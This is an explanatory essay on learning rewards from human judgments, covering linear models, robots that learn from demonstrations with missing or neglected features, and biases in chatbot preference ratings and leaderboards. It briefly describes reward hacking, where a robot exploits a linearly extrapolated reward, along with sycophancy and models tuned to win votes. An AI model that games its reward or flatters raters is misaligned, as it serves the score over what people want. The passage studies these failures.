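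A sum works well when each feature is *conditionally monotone*, meaning that more of it predicts a better outcome whatever the values of the other features. The true formula need not resemble a sum. In one experiment, an ellipse's value was computed entirely from products of pairs of features, so greyness counted for more in a large ellipse than in a small one, yet a sum with equal weights still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. If a feature is best at a middle value, designers can often recode it to make it monotone, as Katz and colleagues did with speed.

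A linear model's accuracy depends partly on how its inputs are coded. Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. In that 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them did better than the linear models of their own judgments. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios in the models had very skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. With the rescaled ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

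Noise also favours a weighted sum. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, points out that random error in the outcomes, like an independent omitted feature, shrinks all the expected weights equally and so leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Error in the features smooths out sharp thresholds, such as those of the evaluator who accepts a path only if it stays clear of the laptop and keeps the cup level. On a graph of clearance against levelness, the paths she accepts fill a rectangle with a sharp corner. If the robot measures both features imprecisely, a path measured just inside the corner may lie outside it, and the boundary that best separates good paths from bad ones becomes a curve. With more error, the curve approaches a straight line, which a weighted sum can represent, so a linear model loses less by ignoring the shape of her preference, even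 though the preference itself has not changed.

Small samples are another reason to keep the linear model. Dawes reports that regression needs about 15 or 20 observations per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The Illinois data had 9 students per feature, and equal weights predicted better, at 0.60 to 0.57. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per feature, and the fitted weights predicted clearly better, at 0.46 to 0.34. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains that equal weights have an advantage on new data because they are not estimated from a sample, so they cannot fit its noise or be distorted by a few outliers.

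The same arithmetic is a reason to prefer a linear reward to a more complicated one. With ten features, a linear reward has ten weights, and adding a term for every pair of features brings the total to 55. At 15 answers per coefficient, the evaluator would have to answer 825 queries instead of 150. Both numbers are probably too low, because a choice between two options carries less information than a numerical outcome. Kitch and Shah, who criticise linear models, acknowledge that these models need fewer evaluations and are easier to interpret. Their own monotone model reduced the avoidable error on hotel ratings by up to 69%, but they call the benefit modest compared with the noise in the data.

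Readable weights also let people argue about values separately from facts. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their handgun ammunition, and people argued publicly for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The city council accepted the resulting bullet, which had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

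### The flat maximum

Random and equal weights can perform about as well as carefully chosen ones because quite different weights often give nearly the same scores. Psychologists call this the *flat maximum* because accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary around their best values.

Suppose an evaluator's true weights on two standardised features are (0.8, 0.2), and the program uses (0.5, 0.5). The true weights make one unit of the first feature worth four units of the second, while the program trades them one for one. If r is the correlation between the features, then

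- the variance of the true score is 0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × r = 0.68 + 0.32r
- the variance of the program's score is 0.5(1 + r)
- the covariance of the two scores is also 0.5(1 + r).

Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives

correlation between the scores = √[0.5(1 + r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)].

| Correlation between the features | Correlation between the scores | Pairs of options ranked the same way |
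|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 83% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 74% |

The last column assumes that the features are normally distributed. When the features are positively correlated, an option that is good on one tends to be good on the other, so it scores well under either set of weights.

Wainer's argument shows why the maximum is flat. With a single standardised feature, using the wrong weight loses a share of the outcome's variance equal to the square of the error. If the best weight is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 loses only 1%. If the best weight could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, using 0.5 loses about 2% on average for each independent feature. (Wainer's published figure is half that, because the calculation omits a division by the width of the interval.)

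### Good predictions from wrong weights

Because of the flat maximum, a linear model can predict an evaluator's choices well even when its weights are wrong. This helps a designer who only wants to predict choices, but it makes good predictions weak evidence that the weights reflect what the evaluator values.

Suppose an evaluator's true weights on two features are (0.8, 0.2), but her choices are noisy, so these weights predict only 75% of her answers. If the features are uncorrelated and both they and the noise are normally distributed, the weights (0.5, 0.5) predict about 71%. On a test of 100 new comparisons, the two sets disagree about 17 times, and the true weights are right in about 11 of those cases. The wrong weights would do at least as well as the true ones in roughly one such test in six, even though they misstate her exchange rate between the features by a factor of four.

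In the 1972 talk, Dawes praised linear models as practical tools but called them "lousy models of human judgment", because almost any data fit them easily. Paul Hoffman had already described a linear model of a judge as *paramorphic* in 1960, meaning that it simulates the judgments whether or not the judge actually weighs and adds anything. Reading the weights as the judge's values is a stronger claim, and researchers seldom check the linearity it assumes. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of 83 biomedical papers that used linear regression, only 15 of which directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

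A designer can make the test stricter by choosing queries in which a gain on one feature usually comes with a loss on the other. If the features had a correlation of −0.5, the wrong weights in this example would predict about 66% of the answers instead of 71%, while the right weights would still predict 75%.

### Options worth choosing between

When features trade off, wrong weights are easier to detect, but they also lead to worse choices. McClelland (1978) argues in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that real decisions nearly always involve such features. Suppose a robot has a hundred possible paths for the mug. If one path passes closer to the laptop than another and also takes longer, nobody who cares about clearance and time would choose it. After the robot discards all such paths, every remaining path that has more clearance than another also takes longer.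 Clearance and time saved are therefore negatively correlated among these paths, even if they were positively correlated in the full set.

McClelland estimated the correlation between the two features for a family of typical trade-off curves and found values between −0.73 and −1. When the options lie on a quarter circle, so that the squares of the two feature values add up to 1, his estimate was −0.93. At that value, the scores under weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) have a correlation of only 0.30.

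This figure overstates the harm, because a robot only has to pick one good path, not score every path correctly. On the quarter circle, the best option for the evaluator with weights of (0.8, 0.2) has feature values of 0.97 and 0.24 and is worth 0.82 to her. A robot that assumed equal weights would pick the option with 0.71 on both features, which is worth 0.71 to her, or 86% of the best. If it swapped her two weights, it would pick an option worth only 47% of the best.

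McClelland concludes that rough weights usually suffice as long as their order is right. He cites an evaluation of 24 cars on 11 attributes by the Automobile Club of Southern California. Equal weights selected a car that scored 13% lower than the best one under the club's own weights. Weights based only on the order of importance selected the same car as the club's weights. This supports using rough linear models, but a wrong model of the evaluator can also get the order wrong, as in Kitch and Shah's examples.

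McClelland also reanalysed the Denver ammunition data using two features, stopping power and the avoidance of severe injury. Only three of the 80 bullets could score highest under any pair of weights. For someone who put a weight of 0.7 on stopping power, equal weights would have selected a bullet with 65% of the value of the best one. Dawes counted eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and harm. Eight exceeds three because of a further limit of the linear model, which is that some reasonable compromises can never win, since a more lopsided option scores higher whatever the weights.

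### When a machine optimises the reward

The main objection to applying these results to reward learning is that the psychologists' formulas ranked options that already existed, such as the applicants before an admissions committee. A robot can search through thousands of paths, or invent new ones, to find the behaviour with the highest reward, and that behaviour may be unlike anything the evaluator has judged.

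A linear reward offers no protection here, because it trades features off at the same rates everywhere. Suppose the evaluator who stops caring about clearance beyond 30 cm has only compared paths below that distance. The program correctly learns that each 10 cm of clearance adds 1 and each second subtracts 0.25. If each further 10 cm takes 2 seconds, the fitted reward for moving from 30 cm to 90 cm rises by 6 for clearance and falls by 3 for time, a net gain of 3. The evaluator sees a loss of 3, because the extra clearance is worth nothing to her. The robot would keep moving outward until it reached the edge of the desk, even though the model had fitted her answers perfectly.

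Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that any unsuitable model class can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a machine scores highly on the reward it was given by doing something people do not want.

A defender of the linear model can reply that the robot should stay within the range of clearances and travel times that the evaluator has already judged. Before leaving that range, it should ask her about paths just outside it and refit the weights. This works well when her preferences change smoothly, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. For a gently bending curve, halving the range cuts the largest error of the best straight line to about a quarter, but at a kink, such as the 30 cm threshold, the error falls only by half. At a sudden jump, as with an evaluator who refuses any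 path within 5 cm of the laptop, the error does not fall at all.

In the example above, the robot would stop at 30 cm and ask the evaluator to compare clearances of 30 and 40 cm with equal travel times. She would pick the wider path 73% of the time if the old weight still applied, but she actually picks it half the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 27 answers, if the designer accepts a 5% risk of seeing a preference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is. The robot would then learn not to leave more than 30 cm of clearance.

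But those 27 answers cover only one feature over one 10 cm stretch. If a robot with ten features has to repeat this every time it enters a new range, the linear model loses much of its advantage of needing few queries. The program also learns different weights in different places, so its reward is in effect a curve made of short straight pieces.

The designer must limit combinations of features as well as each feature separately, because an evaluator may have seen close paths and fast paths but never a path that was both. A program can detect that gap in its own records, but it can't detect a gap in something it doesn't measure. A robot that measures only clearance and travel time could keep both well within the familiar range while swinging the coffee past the evaluator's elbow for the first time, and it would have no signal that it should ask her.

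## The case that the robot has the wrong features

Asking an evaluator about clearance and travel time will not teach a robot to keep hot coffee away from the evaluator's elbow. Some researchers therefore think the problem lies in the list of features. In their view, a weighted sum works well enough once the robot measures what people care about and knows which of those things they had in mind while teaching. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the features limit which rewards a robot can learn, even if it combines them with a neural network, which is more flexible than a weighted sum.

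### Missing, unattended and irrelevant features

Suppose the evaluator teaches by demonstration, guiding the robot's arm across the desk by hand. If the robot has no feature for the arm's distance from her elbow, no weight can express her concern about that distance. Her concern instead distorts the weights on the features the robot does have.

The laptop presents a different problem. The robot measures the mug's clearance from the laptop, and she wants the mug to stay away, but keeping it level while steering the arm takes all her attention. Her paths pass the laptop at 15 cm, then 50 cm, then 25 cm, so the program finds no consistent pattern and gives clearance a weight near zero. Clearance is an *underspecified* feature, because it matters to her but her demonstrations conveyed it poorly.

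The robot also measures its distance to an apple on the desk, though she doesn't care about the apple. If the apple lies where her paths never go, the program may give that distance a positive weight, as if she had been avoiding the apple. The robot will then make detours around apples.

A designer can fix the elbow fault by adding a measurement, the laptop fault by teaching the robot more, and the apple fault by removing the apple from the feature list. Confusing these faults can make matters worse. For example, deleting every feature with a weight near zero would delete laptop clearance and keep the apple.

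### Tracing a missing feature by hand

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the evaluator teach the missing feature directly. When she pushes the arm and the robot's existing features explain the push poorly, the robot prompts her for *feature traces*. To teach it about the laptop, she places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

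The feature should only fall along a trace. A neural network receives the raw positions of the arm's joints and the objects, and learns to output a number φ that respects this order. For two states s and s′, the model is

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with a feature value in place of the reward. Every pair of states in a trace is a training example. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 pairs tell the network that all ten traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and uses it to update the weight.

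This method can also repair some of the errors that earlier sections attributed to the shape of the reward. An evaluator who stops caring about clearance beyond 30 cm would end her traces there, so the feature would reach its lowest value at 30 cm. If the network keeps the feature at that value for greater distances, the robot gains nothing by moving farther out. But the traces show only that 10 cm is worse than 20 cm and 20 cm is worse than 30 cm, not which of the two steps matters more to her. The weighted sum still treats equal steps in the network's output as equally valuable.

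Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm, with an expert tracing six features. The learned features generally became more accurate with more traces. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the resulting reward was closer to the true one than a reward that a neural network learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. A trace isolates one feature and includes bad states, whereas a demonstration mostly visits good states, and the robot has to learn from it both what matters and how to trade it off.

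They then asked 12 people to trace three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. The features these people taught were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on them still beat the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had given those demonstrations on the physical robot. When the same researchers later had people teach every feature from scratch, the method usually did better, but the results were less clear for features that novices had taught in simulation.

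The 12 participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and that a concern such as comfort may be too abstract to trace. The researchers also chose the network's inputs. The network learned poorly from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data, so they gave it one or the other. Making that choice requires already knowing that the laptop feature depends on position and the cup feature on tilt.

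A robot can also have a feature but measure it wrongly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a laptop that had a vase on top of it during training. If the laptop later moves and the vase stays, the robot cannot determine which object its feature should follow. A robot that treats every unexplained correction as a sign of a missing feature will keep adding laptop features, and each one creates another chance of a spurious correlation. Lourenço and colleagues instead use the corrections to work out which object the old feature belongs to, then retrain the feature with that object in new positions.

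Mehta and Losey deal with missing features by not using a feature list. They train a neural network on the raw state so that it gives the evaluator's demonstrations, corrections and preferred paths higher rewards than slightly altered versions of them. If the designer has useful features, the network can take them as extra inputs. Bobu and colleagues got better results by teaching features separately, but they compared their method with a different network that learned from demonstrations alone, so their results do not show which of these two approaches is better.

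### One β for each feature

In the laptop example, the robot already measured clearance, and the evaluator neglected it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a paper from May, address this case. The usual model has a single rationality parameter β, but they give each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ).

A high value of βᵢ means that the demonstrations follow feature i closely, and zero means that they ignore it.

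A single β leaves the exchange rates between features intact, but a separate β for each feature can distort them, because the data then determine only each product βᵢwᵢ. Suppose an evaluator's true weights are 1 per 10 cm of clearance and −0.25 per second, and her β is 0.25 for clearance and 1 for time. The products are then 0.25 and −0.25, so a program that assumes a single β would infer that she would wait only 1 second for 10 cm of clearance, instead of 4.

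When β is zero, every weight on clearance fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who wasn't watching it.

### Variance as a sign of neglect

Merker and colleagues compute how much each feature varies across demonstrations to find out which ones the evaluator may have neglected. A person who is trying to keep the cup level will tilt it by a similar amount each time, while her distance from the laptop will vary if she isn't paying attention to it.

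Whether a variance is large depends on the feature and the scene, so they simulate demonstrators to find out what variances to expect. For each of the 16 possible subsets of four features, they simulate a demonstrator who optimises the features in that subset and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and record the variance of every feature. This gives two *reference distributions* of variance per feature, one for demonstrators who optimised it and one for those who did not.

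Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance in clearance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the evaluator neglected clearance and 0.1 if she did not. Suppose also that the variance in tilt has a likelihood of 0.05 if she neglected tilt and 0.5 if she did not. If all four sets are equally plausible beforehand, their posterior probabilities are as follows.

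| Neglected features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 13% |
| Clearance | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 78% |
| Tilt | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 1% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 8% |

The robot would infer that she neglected clearance. Each added feature doubles the number of possible feature sets, so eight features give 256. A language model first removes features that look irrelevant to the task, partly to keep this number down.

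Variance is an imperfect sign of neglect. An evaluator who always keeps the mug at least 30 cm from the laptop, but doesn't care how much farther away it goes, might pass at 35 cm once and 80 cm the next time. Her clearance varies widely even though she was paying attention to it. Conversely, if the laptop sat in a far corner during every demonstration, clearance would hardly vary, and the test would tend to classify it as well taught. Merker and colleagues list such poor coverage among the causes of underspecification, but a test based on high variance is badly suited to detecting it.

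### Asking for better demonstrations

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. It might say that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and ask the evaluator to focus on that. The program then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. For the original batch, it uses a low β for distance to the laptop and a high β for the other features. For the new batch, these values are reversed.

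The weight of clearance relative to tilt then depends on comparing the two batches of demonstrations. The program infers the weight of tilt mostly from the original batch and the weight of clearance mostly from the new one, and it assumes that the evaluator was equally careful about each. If the request makes her twice as careful about the laptop as she had been about the cup, the program will give clearance about twice the weight it should have.

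Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated evaluators who gave ten demonstrations of carrying a coffee cup while ignoring one or two of four features. The evaluators then gave up to five more demonstrations about the features the robot named. The researchers scored the result by averaging the true rewards of the 20 test paths with the highest learned reward, as a share of the range across all test paths. Targeted requests led to higher scores than requests about randomly chosen features, whether evaluators neglected one feature or two, though with two the size of the advantage depended on the pair. The advantage remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the scene, because GPT-5.2 filtered them out. These simulated evaluators followed the per-feature model exactly, so the results test the procedure but not whether the model describes people accurately.

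Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed a *rollout*, moving the mug according to its current estimate of the reward. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the score of the learned reward.

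| Request | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Named feature, different β for each batch | +0.021 |
| Named feature, same β for all demonstrations | −0.017 |

Only demonstrations about a named feature improved the reward, by about 2% of the range. The last row shows that this improvement disappeared when the program treated all demonstrations alike. When Merker and colleagues applied the different values of β in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from telling the program which feature to learn from each batch. Merker and colleagues argue that only the named-feature condition justifies giving the program this information, because otherwise the robot cannot know what the person was attending to. The participants' own reports support this, since after a rollout they often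 misidentified the feature that the robot had got wrong.

People who were told which feature to attend to still interpreted the request differently. Some took the request about the laptop to mean that they should show a safe working distance, and others moved the mug as far away as they could. The standard deviation of participants' average distances from the laptop was 0.137 with guidance and 0.062 without it. An exaggerated demonstration is a poor basis for estimating the exchange rate between features, because it shows which way the weight should go but overstates its size.

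### Editing the robot's beliefs before it asks

Demonstrating again is hard for someone who struggled the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. The usual method would start from the beliefs the robot formed from the demonstrations. But if the person neglected clearance while demonstrating, the robot may have wrongly concluded that they don't care about it, and be confident that its weight is near zero. The robot would then use its early queries to correct that mistake.

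The researchers therefore edit the robot's beliefs about the weights before the first query. They summarise these beliefs as a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for each weight. Features that the evaluator taught well keep their means and spreads. For neglected features, the program discards what the demonstrations seemed to show. It sets the means of irrelevant features to zero, with a spread that depends on how confident the language model is that they are irrelevant. In the coffee example, the edit might look like this.

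| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight according to demonstrations | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level cup | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Clearance from laptop | Neglected | 0.0 ± 0.1 | No information |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.11 |

The last figure assumes that the language model labeled the apple irrelevant in nine out of ten attempts. The robot then chooses the queries expected to be most informative, as usual. Most of its uncertainty now concerns clearance, so it tends to choose pairs of paths that differ in clearance, without separate instructions to do so.

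Merker and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. On average, editing the beliefs raised the score by 13.0% over standard active learning after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a scene where the arm carried a sharp utensil and the simulated evaluator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the benefit came from discarding the false evidence about neglected ones. But if the robot infers that the evaluator neglected a feature she actually taught well, it discards good evidence and has to ask for it again.

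They also had a real robot arm carry a knife past a stove and a cat. When the original demonstrations had neglected the cat, the best paths under standard active learning still passed substantially closer to it after ten queries than the best paths from the edited beliefs. The feature list had another weakness that more queries would not correct. The robot measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass near the edge of the stove while the feature still showed plenty of room.

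### Answers about one feature at a time

The robot can also tell the evaluator which feature to focus on when she compares two paths. This makes her answers more informative about that feature, but she no longer weighs it against the others. If she looks only at the laptop, she will tend to choose the path farther from it whether that path takes 1 extra second or 20. Her answers then can't be used to infer how much time or levelness she would give up for clearance.

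In the simulations, when the evaluator had neglected one feature, focused answers improved the learned reward at first, but it got worse as more answers came in. When the robot started from unedited beliefs, focused answers led to a plateau below the level that ordinary answers reached. Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to their requirement that the length of the weight vector not exceed 1. Suppose all four features deserve a weight of 0.5, which gives a vector of length 1. If focused answers push the weight on clearance up to 0.9, the other three can be at most 0.25 each. The robot would then weight clearance 3.6 times as heavily as each of the other features, even though no one had compared them.

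A study with 12 people tested both ideas on two tasks. Editing the beliefs and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. Naming the feature also made the comparisons easier, reducing the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But one participant was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". The study stopped at ten queries per task, so it does not show whether the decline that appeared later in simulation would also occur with people's answers. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature, but leave that to future work.

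Although there were only twelve participants, each tried every condition, which was enough to detect the main effects. The bigger limitation of both studies is that the researchers told participants the four goals and always named the right feature. In the October study, simulated demonstrators had provided the original teaching, and the program received the correct diagnosis of which features they had neglected. The May study scored participants against a reward that weighted all four goals equally, so a participant who cared more about the laptop than about the tilt of the cup would have lowered the score by teaching her own preference. The studies therefore show that a correct diagnosis helps a robot learn goals that researchers have chosen, but not how well the methods recover a person's own preferences.

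### Asking people for their reasons

Researchers can find out more directly which features mattered by asking evaluators. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people not only which option they prefer, but also which is better on each feature and, in their own words, what drove their choice. The program treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the values of those features between the two options and records the same answer again, which creates new training data without asking the evaluator anything more.

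Suppose a hurried evaluator gives each 10 cm of clearance a weight of 1 and each second a weight of −0.75. She compares a path that has 30 cm of clearance and takes 6 seconds with one that has 10 cm and takes 10 seconds. She picks the first and says it stays clear of the laptop. The program then swaps the times and records that she would still prefer the path with 30 cm of clearance, but she would choose the 10 cm path 73% of the time. Fitting the real and invented answers together gives time a weight of zero, because the chosen path is 4 seconds faster in one and 4 seconds slower in the other.

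She may not have mentioned time because both features favored the same option and one reason seemed enough. Peng and colleagues treat an unmentioned feature as unimportant, which is close to the mistake that Merker and colleagues try to correct in demonstrations. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that the person never cares about the feature.

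Their method learned faster than plain comparisons in simulation, especially when only one of six features mattered. It also learned faster with real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 matched to a list of eight features. In a further study, 36 people chose between mushrooms, with 12 people for each type of query. Those who also described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. But the researchers had given every participant a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. The study shows that people can report which terms of a formula mattered, which is easier than reporting what influenced their own judgment.

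### Who writes the list

All these methods except feature tracing and the raw-state network need someone to supply a list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues cite work in which a language model writes that list, but in their own experiments GPT-5.2 only removes features from a list that the researchers wrote. If a language model proposed "distance to the person's elbow" in the coffee example, the robot could use that feature only if it could measure the distance. Generating a long list as a precaution also adds irrelevant features, which can pick up spurious weight.

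The filter depends on evaluators caring about the same features as a typical person. The model is prompted to reject a feature unless a typical person would clearly consider it necessary for the task. It can reject a marker pen on the desk, which is right for most people, but if an evaluator wants the mug kept away from a treasured pen, the filter would remove her preference before the robot asked its first question. In the October method, ordinary comparisons could gradually restore the preference, because that method only pulls the weight towards zero. Focused comparisons would not restore it, because the program is built on the assumption that she ignores every feature it has not named.

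Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask the evaluator whether the features it is uncertain about matter to her. Asking about the rejected features too would protect the owner of the pen, and would take one short question per feature. It would not help with her elbow unless someone had already listed it as a feature.

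## Unintended features in ratings of chatbot answers

People who rate chatbot answers often respond to features that the company training the chatbot does not want to reward. This is the reverse of the problem in which a robot lacks a feature that its owner cares about. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. The company fits a Bradley-Terry reward to these choices, usually with a neural network in place of a weighted sum, and trains the chatbot to give answers with a higher reward.

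The company wants the votes to reflect helpfulness and accuracy, but raters may also prefer an answer because it is longer, has neat headings, sounds confident or agrees with them. These preferences can outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Asking for separate ratings on several dimensions, including accuracy, improved language models' evaluations but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

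### Finding the features in the votes

Earlier researchers usually began with a feature they already suspected of affecting ratings. Singhal and colleagues studied length, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied overconfidence. This approach can miss a feature that nobody thought to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract the features from the answers themselves.

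The method first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for any one pair. To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model uses that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the description if its labels don't correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test.

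The last step is a logistic regression on the votes, with one feature at a time:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the difference between the answers on that feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β and γ are the fitted weights. Because ℓ is in the equation, β measures the feature's effect among answers of similar length. The table shows some of the results, converted to changes in the predicted chance of winning a comparison.

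| Feature of the answer | Source of the votes | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena, a public chatbot ranking | +19 |
| Refusing the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | HH-RLHF, ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness | −14 |
| Giving a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit comments | +8 |
| Asserting definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM, conversations about values | −8 |
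| Framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism | Community Alignment, also about values | +12 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Emphasising environmental sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

Confidence makes an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in PRISM, where researchers encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics such as abortion. An emphasis on criticism and negative consequences also makes an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit, but less likely in Community Alignment. Developers often train one reward model on several of these datasets, so opposite preferences can cancel out.

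In the answers Movva and colleagues read, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The regression has no term for relevance, so the sustainability coefficient includes raters' dislike of irrelevant material, as the omitted-feature formula predicts. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the Community Alignment raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A chatbot trained on these votes could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it. The other effects in the table could also reflect omitted features, because each regression includes only one feature and length. Movva and colleagues say that they cannot be sure any of these features causes people's choices.

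The extracted features explain a large part of the votes, though the share varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A logistic regression on the features scored 0.672 on average, and a neural reward model scored 0.766. The regression achieved 93% of the neural model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. One possible reason is that the features describe the answers without the prompt, so they cannot capture whether an answer is right for its question. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the study did not measure how much accuracy raters will give up for style.

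The regression also cannot show which preferences are unintended. LMArena users who voted against refusals were often voting for toxic or otherwise unsafe answers, and they may have wanted those answers. A developer who disagrees has to overrule them. Movva and colleagues did this by reversing the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited votes picked the safe answer in 46% of cases on a standard safety test, compared with 9% before the edit and 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test changed by less than the margin of error.

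### Style control in public rankings

LMArena began as Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with a strength score for each chatbot instead of a weight for each feature. A chatbot can therefore gain a high score by writing long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction called *style control*. As LMSYS (2024) explains, they added style to the regression as a further set of variables:

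P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B + γ · style difference).

The style difference covers length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, each with its own weight in γ. The scores then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose a chatbot called Verbose is compared with one called Terse 1,000 times. In half of the comparisons the two answers are equally long, and Verbose wins 45%. In the other half Verbose's answer is 200 words longer, and Verbose wins 60%. We can express these results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

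| | Verbose's lead over Terse |
|---|---|
| Without style control | +17 points |
| With style control | −35 points |
| Estimated effect of 200 extra words | +105 points |

Verbose wins 52.5% of all comparisons, so it ranks first without the correction. The correction puts Terse first, because Terse wins more often when length is equal. In the real ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third once LMSYS controlled for style.

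This correction assumes that the effect of style is separate from the quality of the answer. Suppose raters don't care about length, but Verbose's extra 200 words contain a worked example that the user needed. The votes could be the same. The regression would still estimate a 105-point effect of length, because it includes length but not completeness as a variable. Verbose would then deserve its 17-point lead, and style control would remove it. Headings can also make an answer better, for example by helping a reader find a step in long instructions.

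In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emojis and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. An experiment could test whether raters like a feature itself or the quality that tends to accompany it. For length, a developer could write two longer versions of an answer, one with no new content and one with the worked example, and ask people to compare each with the original. If people prefer the padded version to the original, they like length itself.

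Style control also assumes that a feature has the same effect on every question. Raters may want detail when they ask how a vaccine works and one word when they ask whether a shop is open. A single weight on length averages these preferences, so it corrects too much on one kind of question and too little on the other.

Which features to control for depends on the purpose of the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second public ranking, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time makes sense for comparing the text of the answers, but less sense for choosing a chatbot to use every day, since the user has to wait for slow answers. Similarly, an uncorrected ranking is a better guide to which chatbot people would vote for, even if they would vote for it because of its bullet points.

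A developer can also train a model directly for votes. In April 2025, LMArena's site included a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its policies and added the publicly released version to the ranking. Style control can limit the gain from such training only for the features on its list.

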